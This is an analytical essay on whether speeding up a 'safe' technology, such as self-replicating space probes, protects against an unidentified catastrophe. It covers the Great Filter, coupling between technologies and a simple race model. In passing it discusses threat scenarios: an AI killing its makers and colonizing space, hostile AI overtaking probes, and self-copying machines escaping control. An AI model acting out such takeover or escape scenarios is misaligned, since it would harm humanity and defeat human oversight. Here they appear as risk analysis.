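# Whether speeding up a chosen safe technology protects against a danger that cannot be identified

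## Speeding a safe technology against an unknown danger

Differential technological development is the strategy of trying to slow technologies that endanger humanity and speed up helpful ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and people who worry about catastrophe have since applied it mostly to biotechnology and artificial intelligence. They usually know which danger they fear, so someone worried about a laboratory-made virus, for example, can pay for vaccines.

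The case is harder when nobody can identify the danger. Some people think a future technology is likely to ruin humanity but cannot say which one. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) ranks the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, and lists "Something unforeseen" between runaway nanotechnology and physics experiments gone wrong. Bostrom thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had already imagined every serious risk. People cannot slow a technology they cannot identify, but they can still speed up a different one.

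Suppose a foundation takes this fear seriously and looks for a harmless technology to fund that would protect people whatever the danger turned out to be. It chooses life support for a permanent settlement away from Earth, such as crops that grow under lamps and machines that recycle air and water. The foundation's money lets engineers finish the settlement in fifty years instead of sixty, and the unknown technology is due in fifty-five. So the money seems to turn a catastrophe that kills everybody into one that leaves survivors.

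That works only if the unknown technology still takes fifty-five years. The foundation's money also pays for better sensors, hardier crops and trained engineers, some of which may also speed up the unknown technology. If the money shortens both waits by the same proportion, the catastrophe comes in about forty-six years, nine years earlier than it would have and still before the settlement.

The *chosen path* is the technology someone proposes to speed up because it looks safe and protective. The *dangerous path* is the technology that would end in catastrophe, whether or not anyone can name it. The foundation wants a *hedge*, an action that limits the loss if a feared outcome occurs, taken without knowing whether it will. *Independence* means that speeding up the chosen path doesn't change the speed of the dangerous path. *Coupling* is the effect that speeding up one technology has on the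 speed of another. It comes in degrees and can be negative, as when a safe technology takes customers, staff or money away from a harmful one. The foundation is relying on independence, or something close to it.

### Reordering inventions instead of banning them

In 2002 Bostrom described the strategy as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while hastening beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". All his examples addressed known threats. He wanted defences against hostile nanotechnology to be developed before the weapons spread. He also wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons.

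*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) restates this as a formal principle with two parts. The first is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", particularly those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). The second is to accelerate beneficial technologies, particularly those that reduce "the existential risks posed by nature or by other technologies". The newer wording adds natural hazards and replaces implementation with development. Both versions call for slowing some technologies and speeding up others, but a funder who cannot identify the danger can only do the second.

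Bostrom argued in 2002 that a ban on a dangerous technology would be extremely difficult to enforce completely, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may still do enough good, but with destructive robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal to humanity.

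Bans have a slightly better record than that. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviewed many of them and found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible, expensive facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Countries have largely kept to the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, while American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s mostly failed because code spreads easily. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, still finds Bostrom too dismissive, because imperfect bans can be worth having, just as house locks are even though they won't stop a determined burglar. This dispute hardly affects the foundation, since a legislature cannot ban something it cannot describe.

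The preference for reordering rests on a broader idea, the technology completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He did not treat this as certain, since some capabilities might stay out of reach however long people tried, and some feasible technologies might never find a developer. But if the conjecture is even roughly right, a ban only delays a technology, though people can still choose the order in which technologies arrive.

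The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Sandberg imagines a history in which people invent vaccines before they begin long sea voyages, which spares the New World its great epidemics. In another, rockets come before nuclear weapons, so humanity might have settlements off the planet by the time it can destroy itself. Bostrom advised in 2019 that protective technologies should ideally precede the destructive ones they guard against, and that if they cannot, the gap should be as short as possible.

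The conjecture also limits what funding a hedge can achieve. Researchers often argue that cutting their funding is futile because somebody else will do the work. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in the online summary *Differential technological development*, Bostrom remarks that one almost never hears this argument against increasing funding, although it seems to apply equally well there. By this reasoning, the settlement would eventually exist without the foundation's grant. The grant only brings it forward by ten years, so speeding up the dangerous path even modestly can cancel the gain.

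In 2009, Bostrom described two ways a neglected technology could still arrive. Someone may reach the capability indirectly, through some other technology, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". Both routes are forms of coupling. If progress elsewhere eventually delivers technologies nobody set out to fund, then the foundation's life-support programme is part of that progress for the dangerous technology. Bostrom had the very long run in mind, so his account doesn't establish whether this would matter in the next fifty years. Still, someone who relies on the conjecture to explain why bans fail cannot assume without further argument that the safe and dangerous technologies are independent.

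### Protection against what?

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted Bostrom's principle for governments, research funders and companies. In a summary of that paper, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

- *Safety technologies* reduce the harm from a risky technology by modifying it. Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, gives the example of permissive action links, the devices that from the 1960s made it harder to misuse a nuclear weapon.
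- *Defensive technologies* reduce the risk and leave the risky technology as it was. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer fits this description, since it does nothing to the computer.
- *Substitute technologies* provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Each of these definitions requires naming a risky technology. An engineer cannot design a lock for a weapon that nobody has conceived, and nobody can offer a substitute without knowing what people would have wanted the original for. Defence looks slightly more promising, because one shelter might protect against several dangers. But a shelter that stops fallout may be useless against a disease that its occupants carry in, and a funder who doesn't know what is coming cannot tell which shelter to build. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method aims to reduce "a specific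 risk", and they say its practical use depends on being able to anticipate or identify a technology's impacts.

Bostrom conceded much the same in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that draws it. He wrote that differential technological development "doesn't really make sense" if every ball's colour comes as a complete surprise. To fix this, he gives the balls different textures, which offer some clue to their colour before they are drawn. He then suggests connecting some of the balls with strings or elastic bands, so that pulling one out drags others along.

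The foundation has felt one ball and believes it is white. It has no information about which ball is black, so it cannot directly check whether a band joins the two.

One reasonable choice is still a technology that protects against many dangers at once. Bostrom's 2002 list of these included information technology, surveillance, the enhancement of human intelligence, and superintelligence, by which he meant a machine intellect far beyond the human one. He granted that superintelligence had dangers of its own, but thought that people would have to face those at some point anyway and that its early arrival would at least help with the other risks. A commenter in an online discussion of *The vulnerable world hypothesis* suggested that drawing some white balls from the urn lightens the colour of the balls still inside, as a century of medical advances has lowered the risk of a man-made pandemic.

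The other option is escape. Nielsen lists self-sustaining space colonies among the projects worth pursuing, since distance would protect them from some, but not all, destructive technologies on Earth. A proposal to race to build self-replicating space probes takes this idea much further. Escape has an advantage for a funder who cannot identify the danger, because a settlement that is out of the danger's reach does not need to counteract it.

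Sandberg concludes, however, that the strategy works best with simple technologies that act directly on the problem, and worst with general-purpose ones, whose effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. A funder who cannot identify the danger is therefore pushed towards the technologies that are hardest to judge. These are probably also the most strongly coupled, since a tool that helps against nearly any danger is likely to be useful for nearly any purpose, including progress along the dangerous path.

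### Disagreement over what counts as protective

Informed people often disagree about which technologies protect against a danger, even when the danger is named. Nielsen has put examples to many of them, and some call one answer obvious while others say the same of the opposite answer.

One of his cases is the "Star Wars" programme, Ronald Reagan's proposal to shield the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts thought the shield, though defensive, would make nuclear war more likely. Peace between the superpowers rested on each side's ability to retaliate. A country with a working shield would have less to fear from retaliation, so it would be less deterred from striking first. The Soviet Union might also have done something rash before the shield was finished.

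People also disagree about brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a machine. Some consider them plainly protective because they might amplify human thinking enough for people to keep up with very intelligent machines. Others think a company or a government could use them to influence or even dominate the wearer. Nielsen thinks the answer will depend on developers' choices, such as who owns the device, how secure it is, and whether open versions exist. A funder deciding today would have to guess what those choices will be.

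Nielsen thinks the judgment is sometimes possible, because flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good on balance often disagree less about what would make it safer. But their clearest cases involve familiar hazards. The analysts who argued over the missile shield knew what the danger was, could estimate how many missiles would get through, and still disagreed. When the danger is unidentified, it is hard to see what evidence could settle the argument. The foundation can say at most that its settlement looks harmless by the standards of known dangers.

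### Von Neumann on holding back one technology

Even if its settlement is both harmless and protective, the foundation still needs the chosen technology to advance without speeding up others. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann gave a reason to doubt that any technology advances alone.

He called stopping particular harmful technologies a "pseudosolution". He wrote that the parts of technology and its underlying sciences are "so intertwined" that only ending all technological progress would permanently hold back any one of them. In his view, useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". He expected even the most constructive scheme for controlling the climate to rely on knowledge that also served climatic warfare. As evidence, he pointed to military secrecy. Governments had worked hard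 to keep classified science separate from open science, but the separation lasted perhaps half a decade.

Von Neumann was writing about restraint, but his argument also applies to speeding technology up. If a government cannot stop a technology because work in neighbouring fields keeps providing what it needs, then anyone who pays for faster work in one of those fields is helping that technology along. Von Neumann came close to this conclusion near the end of the essay, where he wrote that any attempt to find "automatically safe channels" for progress "must lead to frustration". He put his trust instead in a long series of small, sensible decisions.

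Von Neumann doesn't say how much work on one technology helps another. Knowledge that spreads slowly between fields might defeat a ban over a century but speed up a particular rival technology by only a few months. Nor does his argument show that every pair of technologies is linked. Better air recycling may not help anyone build a new weapon. Sandberg takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the order in which technologies arrive can be influenced because many of them develop slowly and independently of one another. Neither offers measurements, and both generalize about technology as a whole. The foundation needs to know about one particular pair, and it can identify only one of the two technologies.

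Von Neumann's half-decade gives a rough sense of the time involved. He allowed that a few years' gain can matter in military affairs, and a few years may also decide a race, but the foundation's programme runs for fifty. What its engineers learn in year ten would be common knowledge by year fifteen even if they tried to keep it secret, leaving someone on the dangerous path thirty-five years to use it. Only the discoveries of the last few years would come too late to do harm. A project that could finish in five years would have a much better claim to independence.

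## The argument for racing to build self-replicating space probes

A self-replicating space probe would fly to another star, mine material there and build copies of itself, which would fly on to more stars. Nobody has built one. Von Neumann worked out the mathematics of machines that copy themselves, and Arthur Burks published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler brought such probes into the debate about why nobody has seen any aliens, according to the introduction to *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026).

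In 2015 lump1, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, urged humanity to develop self-replicating space probes faster as protection against a catastrophe that nobody can identify. The foundation's settlement has much the same purpose, but lump1's plan ends with machines spreading through the galaxy, with or without people. The reason for expecting such a danger came from observations of the night sky.

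### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson started from the fact that space looks dead. Life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach, and he expected technological civilizations to do the same. Even if most of their members preferred to stay home, a few would leave, and the descendants of those few would eventually outnumber everyone else. Hanson gave humanity's descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting such an expansion within a million years. Yet none of the roughly billion trillion stars in the visible universe seems to have produced one. Something must make it extremely rare for dead matter to become a civilization that spreads visibly through space, and Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter.

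Hanson listed nine steps leading to expansion into space: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, present-day humanity, and the expansion itself. At least one step must be far harder than it looks. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) go through one version of his arithmetic, which splits the biology into nine hard steps of its own and gives each a one in a hundred chance. It gives the same odds to finding a suitable star and planet and to avoiding self-destruction. These eleven chances multiply to one in 10<sup>22</sup>, and the observable universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so we should expect roughly one success. Most of the filter in this version lies in the past, but humanity still has only a one per cent chance of avoiding self-destruction.

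If the hard steps are behind us, humanity has already been lucky enough to get past them, but if they are ahead, nearly every civilization that got this far went on to fail. Hanson therefore regarded the discovery of aliens, or of independent life on Mars, as probably bad news, because the easier it was to reach our stage, the more of the filter must remain.

We can't easily settle the question from the history of life. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The attempt almost always fails. In the rare cases where all five locks open in time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average and the last two take 0.24 hours each, even though one is ten times harder than the other. We are likewise looking back on a history in which every step succeeded, so we can infer little about how hard each step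 was from how long it took.

A filter ahead could also be the difficulty of travel between stars rather than a disaster, in which case humanity could live for a very long time and never get far. Wilman and colleagues raise the possibility that civilizations tend to settle at a steady population and energy use, and so never become visible.

### From an empty sky to an unnamed danger

If the filter ahead is a catastrophe, it must destroy nearly every civilization that reaches it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that a catastrophe that destroyed 99 per cent of civilizations would do little to explain the silence, because the remaining one per cent would still have spread. Nuclear war and ecological collapse do not seem that thorough. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million escapes them, but even that would leave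 most of the filter unexplained.

Some kinds of artificial intelligence are also poor candidates for the Great Filter. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports Kenzi Amodei's observation that an AI which killed its makers and colonized the universe would be just as visible as the makers would have been. Similarly, Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that the Great Filter and an unfriendly AI are anti-correlated, so strong evidence for both may be better news than strong evidence for only one. Amodei concluded that people should worry more about everything else, especially whatever might strike before advanced AI. If the known candidates seem too weak, "everything else" includes dangers nobody is preparing for.

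One participant in the same discussion objected that an AI could wipe out a civilization and then never expand into space. That seems right, because the empty sky is evidence only against AI that expands.

There is also a more general reason to expect a catastrophe to come from an unexpected source. In *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy imagine a thousand possible catastrophes, each equally unlikely. Researchers then find evidence that makes one of them a hundred times as likely. The other 999 together are still about ten times as likely as that one. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on having so many equally likely candidates, but the example shows how a well-studied danger can be the largest single risk and still a small part of the total.

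Someone else in the reading group agreed that no known danger seemed deadly enough to be the filter, but concluded that the filter may be behind us. Amodei's reasoning can't settle whether this is right, because it gives a reason to fear an unknown danger only if we already think the filter is ahead.

### The quiet path and the robot path

lump1's comment was a reply to Amodei's views. It takes two paragraphs, which come to this when set out in steps:

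1. If a filter lies in humanity's near future, humanity will probably produce it through some line of development. lump1 calls this the "quiet extinction path".
2. A "Fermi robot path" leads to autonomous robots that copy themselves in space. (The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where all the aliens were.) Completing this path would make civilization visible from afar, so its success cannot be a Great Filter.
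3. The quiet extinction path and the Fermi robot path are therefore different.
4. They are independent and run in parallel, so in effect they are in a race.
5. Nobody can slow the quiet extinction path, because nobody can identify it.
6. If the robots come first, something of human civilization is sure to survive.
7. Humanity should therefore invest heavily in the robots, and quickly, since it knows so little about when the quiet extinction path will end.

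This is a purer form of the foundation's reasoning, and parts of it hold up well. Not knowing when a danger will arrive is a fair reason to hurry, if hurrying helps. lump1 also didn't claim that everything would be fine once the probes were flying.

The problem is in the move from the third step to the fourth. lump1 shows that the two paths end in different places but gives no argument that they are independent. Bread and beer, for example, both need yeast, so a baker who pays for better yeast also helps the brewer.

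### What a probe needs

A probe near another star can't wait for instructions, because a signal from even the nearest one would take more than four years to reach Earth. When the British Interplanetary Society designed its Daedalus starship in the 1970s, it assumed the ship would repair itself and operate autonomously, even though Daedalus only had to fly past its target. A probe that must find ore, build a factory and fix whatever breaks needs much more autonomy. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) discusses work by Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter on AI for such missions, and says each step in this direction leads towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle the whole range of tasks a human mind can.

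The probe also needs factories that run without people. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* describes 3D-printed electric motors, which engineers might one day make from materials available in every star system, and a way to print the circuitry of neural networks from similar materials. The probe needs a compact, powerful energy source too. The LessWrong post *In order to greatly reduce X-risk, design self-replicating spacecraft without AGI* says that a detailed design from 1980 relied on fusion drives. The post proposes a more modest probe and considers nuclear fission instead.

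The technologies needed for a probe overlap with several of the commonly named threats to humanity. Wilman and colleagues list nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human ones), and Turchin and Yampolskiy add nanotechnology and high-energy physics. The overlap with AI is about as large as it could be, since the probe's controller is exactly what many people fear. Reactors and fusion drives are clearly related to weapons. Hanson's own sketch of a fast probe combined two of the threats. It was a self-reproducing machine intelligence, built with nanotechnology and weighing less than a kilogram.

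Probe technology only partly overlaps with dangerous technology. A better fusion drive wouldn't help someone engineer a virus, although the AI that manages a probe's factory might. So if the quiet path to extinction were biological, lump1's robots could be fairly independent of it, at least until the AI became highly capable.

AI also seems likely to arrive well before the rest of the probe. Wilman and colleagues cite Garrett's 2024 argument that AI is advancing much faster than spaceflight, so superintelligent AI will probably appear before humanity has a lasting presence on more than one planet. If so, a general programme to speed up the probe would spend part of its money on AI, which is the component people fear most and the one that needs the least help.

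A defender of lump1 could point out that overlap with these known dangers proves nothing directly about the quiet extinction path, which is by assumption unknown. But to be the Great Filter, the danger must stop nearly every civilization, however different their biology and politics, so ordinary technical progress must lead to it almost every time. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that a filter this universal may not be a particular technology, and may instead come with a certain level of development. In that case, almost anything that raises the general level of development brings the filter closer, and a crash programme in robotics, computing, materials and energy would raise that level a lot. It is therefore hard to believe that a danger universal enough to be the Great Filter would be independent of work on the probes.

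### A half-finished programme

lump1 argued that the robot path cannot be the quiet extinction path because its success would be visible. This is a claim about the finished product. It says nothing about a programme that is three-quarters done.

Somebody will have a factory that copies itself on Earth long before anyone can send one to another star. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes an "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and automated machine tools. If one shed can make another, and nothing interrupts them, twenty-five doublings produce more than a million tonnes of sheds. Centauri Dreams (2017) describes a similar plan for the Moon by Philip Metzger and colleagues. They would land a small set of robots that can almost replicate themselves, and AI and 3D printing would let the robots multiply until space industry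 reached millions of tonnes within a few decades.

The word "almost" matters because people can stop the robots by withholding computer chips for as long as the robots need them from Earth. Engineers working towards an interstellar probe have to remove that dependence, because nobody can deliver chips to another star. They would therefore give up the simplest means of control during the factory work, probably years or decades before the propulsion was ready. The spacecraft post lists, among the open problems, how to be certain of avoiding mutations that escape control and eventually devour Earth. If machines did this and then ran down without ever learning to cross interstellar space, they would leave Earth dead and no sign of themselves for observers elsewhere to detect.

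That would be a quiet extinction on the Fermi robot path. As lump1 said, the two paths lead to different outcomes, but one path may include part of the other.

Timing is also a problem. In 1998, Hanson thought small self-reproducing probes could be built within a few centuries. Even a very successful effort to speed them up would probably take decades, far longer than von Neumann expected secrets to last.

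### What would survive

If the robots do finish first, a probe copying itself around a distant star would fulfill lump1's promise that something from our civilization would survive. But a probe is not a person, and the foundation's settlement would at least have people in it.

The gap comes from using the Great Filter as the measure of success. The filter concerns what an astronomer could see from far away. An AI that exterminates humanity and tiles the universe with computers passes it, as Amodei pointed out, while a peaceful civilization that stays at home for a billion years fails. Somebody who wants people to live should not adopt a standard that ranks the first outcome above the second. A funder might reasonably regard machines as heirs and value their survival for its own sake, but that is a separate moral view, and the argument depends on it if no people travel with the probes or grow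 up at the destination.

It is also unclear what counts as finishing. The probes offer protection only once a distant outpost can repair, supply and direct itself without help from Earth. Launching them isn't enough, because the journey could take decades or centuries, and if the catastrophe strikes Earth during the flight, nobody will be left to correct the mistakes that a first design is bound to contain.

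Even then, Nielsen's caution about space colonies applies to probes too. A plague on Earth can't reach them, but a hostile AI might overtake them with faster probes. An outpost around another star also wouldn't help the billions who remain on Earth unless it somehow prevented the catastrophe, and lump1 never claimed it would.

### Spacecraft without general AI

The LessWrong post on self-replicating spacecraft tries to remove the most worrying component, AGI, from the probe. It calls for a serious design with the computing worked out in advance, down to the decision tree the probe should follow. The first generation could be slow and would not need to travel further than about five parsecs (sixteen light years). The author also hopes the project would attract publicity, and that explaining why the probe has no general AI would teach the public why such AI is dangerous.

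Choosing a design that weakens the coupling is sensible, and lump1 has nothing like it. But it may not work, because a fixed decision tree has to anticipate every sort of ore and every breakdown, and whoever builds the probe will be tempted to hand the difficult parts to whatever AI is available by then. According to the post, Sandberg thought only that a lower-order intelligence "might be adequate". Even if it is, the probe still needs the self-copying factory and the energy source.

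Most of the post concerns evidence, and it makes two different claims. One is that a working probe would make people safer by giving humanity outposts elsewhere. The other is that a working probe would show that people were already safer than they had feared, because a species that can send such probes must have got past the filter. The post compares this second claim to the way astronomers dealt with the threat of a giant asteroid impact. They mapped the big asteroids and found that none was on its way, so they didn't have to move any.

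A survey of this kind changes what people know about the asteroids but doesn't move them. Similarly, drawing up plans for a spacecraft can provide evidence about whether a catastrophe is coming but won't avert it. A commenter on the post objected that the project would reduce uncertainty without changing the average probability. That objection is correct for the probe as evidence, but not for the outposts.

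Some invented numbers show why, and also show a problem that the post doesn't address. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the sky is empty because life is rare, a 20 per cent chance that it is empty because travel between stars is impossible, and a 30 per cent chance that it is empty because civilizations destroy themselves before they can leave. Engineers then try to find out whether a probe could work. If they find that it can't, the silence has a harmless explanation, and in this simple model the chance of catastrophe falls to zero. If they find that it can, that explanation is ruled out, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 30 per cent, the same as before the engineers began.

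So a good design on paper would be slightly bad news. The author expected an agreed design to go most of the way towards showing that the filter is behind us. But it would rule out only the obstacle to spreading that kills nobody, which makes the lethal ones slightly more likely. Many extinct civilizations might also have had good designs. The reassuring evidence would be a probe that reaches another star and copies itself there, and that would arrive only after the dangerous period is over.

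### If everyone else failed

If the filter lies ahead, any plan to escape it, including this one, faces a further difficulty. *Future Filter Fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) explains this difficulty with an old puzzle from decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, but Death finds him there, because Death's plans had always taken his escape to Aleppo into account.

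Shulman argues that if almost every civilization at our stage fails, then civilizations almost never adopt strategies that work. Humanity's adoption of a strategy is therefore strong evidence that the strategy fails. Suppose that a million civilizations reached our stage and that one in a hundred of them, or ten thousand, raced to build probes. If racing worked even one time in a hundred, a hundred civilizations would have sent out probes, and the sky would probably not look empty.

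To escape this, one would have to be very confident that humanity was highly unusual in choosing the plan, and also think the plan very good on its merits. Shulman says that awareness of the Great Filter is too common to help, yet that awareness is what led lump1 to propose the robots. Probes also face a stronger objection than most plans, because their success would be so conspicuous. A civilization that saved itself with bunkers and good government might still exist unseen, so the silence is weaker evidence against bunkers.

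*New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future of Humanity* (2020), a blog post about a lecture by the economist James Miller, compares our situation to that of a climber who believes that everyone who tried the mountain before has died. A sensible climber would avoid the obvious route. Miller and Felton gave the same advice in a 2017 paper that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote. They argue that earlier civilizations most probably tried the cheapest and most promising strategies with the fewest side effects, so the silence should lower our confidence in those strategies most. They would look instead for advantages that earlier civilizations lacked. For example, the universe has aged, and astronomers today may be able to detect things that nobody could have detected a billion years ago.

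Turchin went further and proposed that if every rational plan leads to the same trap, a civilization could let a random generator decide which technologies to develop and which to give up. For a civilization with a hundred failed predecessors, Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest about seven yes-or-no choices, which make 128 combinations and give at best about a one per cent chance of survival. Because randomizing might itself kill everyone if everyone did it, they would first toss a coin to decide whether to randomize. The scheme requires the whole world to accept the result, and they call it a last resort, a "plan D".

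In a reply under Turchin's original post, Vladimir Slepnev compares humanity to a student taking an exam with one question, which is to guess the fruit the examiner has in mind. An equally clever student has already failed, probably by guessing apple, so the second student should avoid apple and doesn't need to choose at random. Slepnev later decided that choosing at random does make sense when students don't know whether they are first or second. Civilizations are in that position, since they cannot exchange information. Either way, racing to build probes looks rather like guessing apple, because it is close to the first idea that occurs to anyone who has just learned why the lack of visible alien civilizations is worrying.

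Shulman still allows that a strategy might improve humanity's chances even if failure remained almost certain. A plan that raised the odds of survival from one in a billion to one in a million, for example, would make survival a thousand times more likely. The objection means that lump1's conclusion cannot be held with confidence, but it leaves open whether the probes are the best use of the money.

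The argument still has a problem wherever the filter lies. If it is ahead of us, there is good reason to fear a danger we cannot identify, but equally good reason to think that probes, the obvious escape, have failed before. If it is behind us, other civilizations' failures no longer count against the probes, but the empty sky no longer gives us a reason to hurry.

### Perhaps no filter lies ahead

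The second possibility has strong support. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the empty sky seemed very surprising only because people multiplied single best guesses together as if those guesses were certain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how single estimates can understate the chance of an empty galaxy. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Someone who uses the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gets one in a billion per star, or about a hundred civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that the galaxy is empty would then be about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average number of civilizations is the same in both cases, but random draws sometimes produce a few very low factors,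 which are enough to leave a galaxy empty.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then does this with realistic ranges, cautiously taking the uncertainty about how easily life begins to span 200 orders of magnitude. Before considering the silence, it finds a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on what counts as evidence. The absence of any settlement in the galaxy raises them much more than failed searches for radio signals, which have little effect.

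Learning that the sky is empty should lower one's estimate of every factor, but it lowers the most uncertain ones furthest. In the model, the typical estimate for how often life arises drops by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while the estimate for how long civilizations last drops by a factor of two at most. The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

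This conclusion reverses if scientists can narrow their uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, but they are far from doing so. The model also assumes that the factors are independent. *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity* (2017), Häggström and Verendel's probabilistic analysis of the filter argument, showed that strong enough correlations can alter the conclusion. Sandberg and colleagues tested two likely sources of correlation and found modest effects.

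An objection that is harder to answer comes from anthropic reasoning, the study of what people should infer from the fact that they exist. On one view, people should favour theories under which many observers are in their position. If life is common and usually dies out only after reaching our stage, many civilizations are at that stage, so this view suggests that the filter is ahead of us. Both *Superintelligence 27* and Turchin and Yampolskiy mention this argument. Philosophers disagree about whether the view is sound, and a funder who rejects it is left with few objections to the model.

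Hanson guessed in 1998 that most of the filter lies in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, and he never claimed that it was mostly ahead. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson describes a later argument of Hanson's that fits this guess. Life on Earth has been evolving for some 3.5 billion years, and the planet may stay habitable for only about one billion more. We would expect intelligence to arrive this late if a few of the evolutionary steps were extremely improbable.

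A filter in the past doesn't make the future safe, as Sandberg says in his own summary of the paper. Humanity could be the only civilization in the universe and still destroy itself. There may well be an unidentified danger, because nobody has thought of everything. But that is a much weaker reason to expect one than a law of nature that has stopped every other civilization, and it doesn't particularly support building probes, whose main advantage as a remedy is that they would be visible from other galaxies.

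### Dangers that expansion would add

Someone who accepts all this could still want the probes as insurance, if spreading out does almost no harm. Deudney (2020), a political scientist, argues in *Dark Skies* that settling space would itself threaten human survival. He thinks space activity has already made nuclear war more likely by giving missiles a route, and he fears that people able to steer asteroids could use them as weapons.

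Deudney's most relevant point here is that nobody on Earth could stop a distant colony that decided to build unsafe AI, as *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* reports. Expansion is supposed to protect some people from a catastrophe on Earth, but the same distance would keep anyone on Earth from stopping them if they were about to cause one. Deudney would keep humanity on Earth for at least a few centuries, although Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* stresses that he does not oppose space exploration itself.

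Deudney's critics have reasonable complaints. The summary argues that he says too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth and ignores how much good a large future in space might contain. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* explains that he bases his forecast on twelve propositions about the rivalry of states, a theory built on how countries compete for territory on one planet. Nobody knows how well it predicts the behaviour of settlements that are months or years of travel apart.

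Uncrewed probes would avoid some of this. They have no governments or grievances, so wars between colonies are not an immediate worry. But loss of control is a bigger problem with probes than with settlers, because probes multiply, and a faulty copy around another star would be harder to correct than any colony on Mars.

Deudney also suggests that we may see no sign of aliens because some expanded into space and killed themselves by doing so, while the others saw the danger and stayed at home. There is no more evidence for this than for any other theory about aliens. But if it is right, and the expanders died before their machines reached the stars, then the Fermi robot path and the quiet extinction path are the same, and speeding up the robots would only bring extinction sooner.

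## The arithmetic of a race between two technologies

lump1 described the safe path and the dangerous path as being in a race. A small model shows how the odds of that race change when somebody speeds up the safe path and the dangerous one speeds up too. The model is an illustration made for the purpose. It isn't a published result, and its numbers are there only because they are easy to follow.

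Suppose the chosen path has the same chance of finishing in every year that it remains unfinished. Call this rate *s* and set it at 0.01, or about 1 per cent a year, which makes the average wait 100 years. The dangerous path has a rate *d* of 0.02, so its average wait is 50 years. In most years neither finishes. When one finally does, it is twice as likely to be the dangerous one, so the chosen path comes first one time in three. For any two rates, the chosen path comes first with probability

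*s* / (*s* + *d*).

Now suppose the foundation pays to speed up the chosen path by a factor *a*. If *a* is 2, *s* rises from 0.01 to 0.02. If the two paths are independent, *d* does not change, and the chosen path's chance of coming first rises from 33 to 50 per cent, which is the gain lump1 was counting on.

### Coupling strength

If the paths are coupled, the foundation's money also changes *d*. When the chosen path speeds up by a factor *a*, the dangerous path speeds up by *a*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the *coupling strength*. The paths are independent when *k* = 0. At *k* = 1 both speed up by the same factor, and at *k* = 0.5 doubling the chosen path's speed makes the dangerous path about 1.41 times as fast. A negative *k* represents displacement, in which speeding up the chosen path slows the dangerous one.

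With both changes in the formula, the chosen path comes first with probability

*as* / (*as* + *a*<sup>*k*</sup>*d*) = *s* / (*s* + *a*<sup>*k*−1</sup>*d*).

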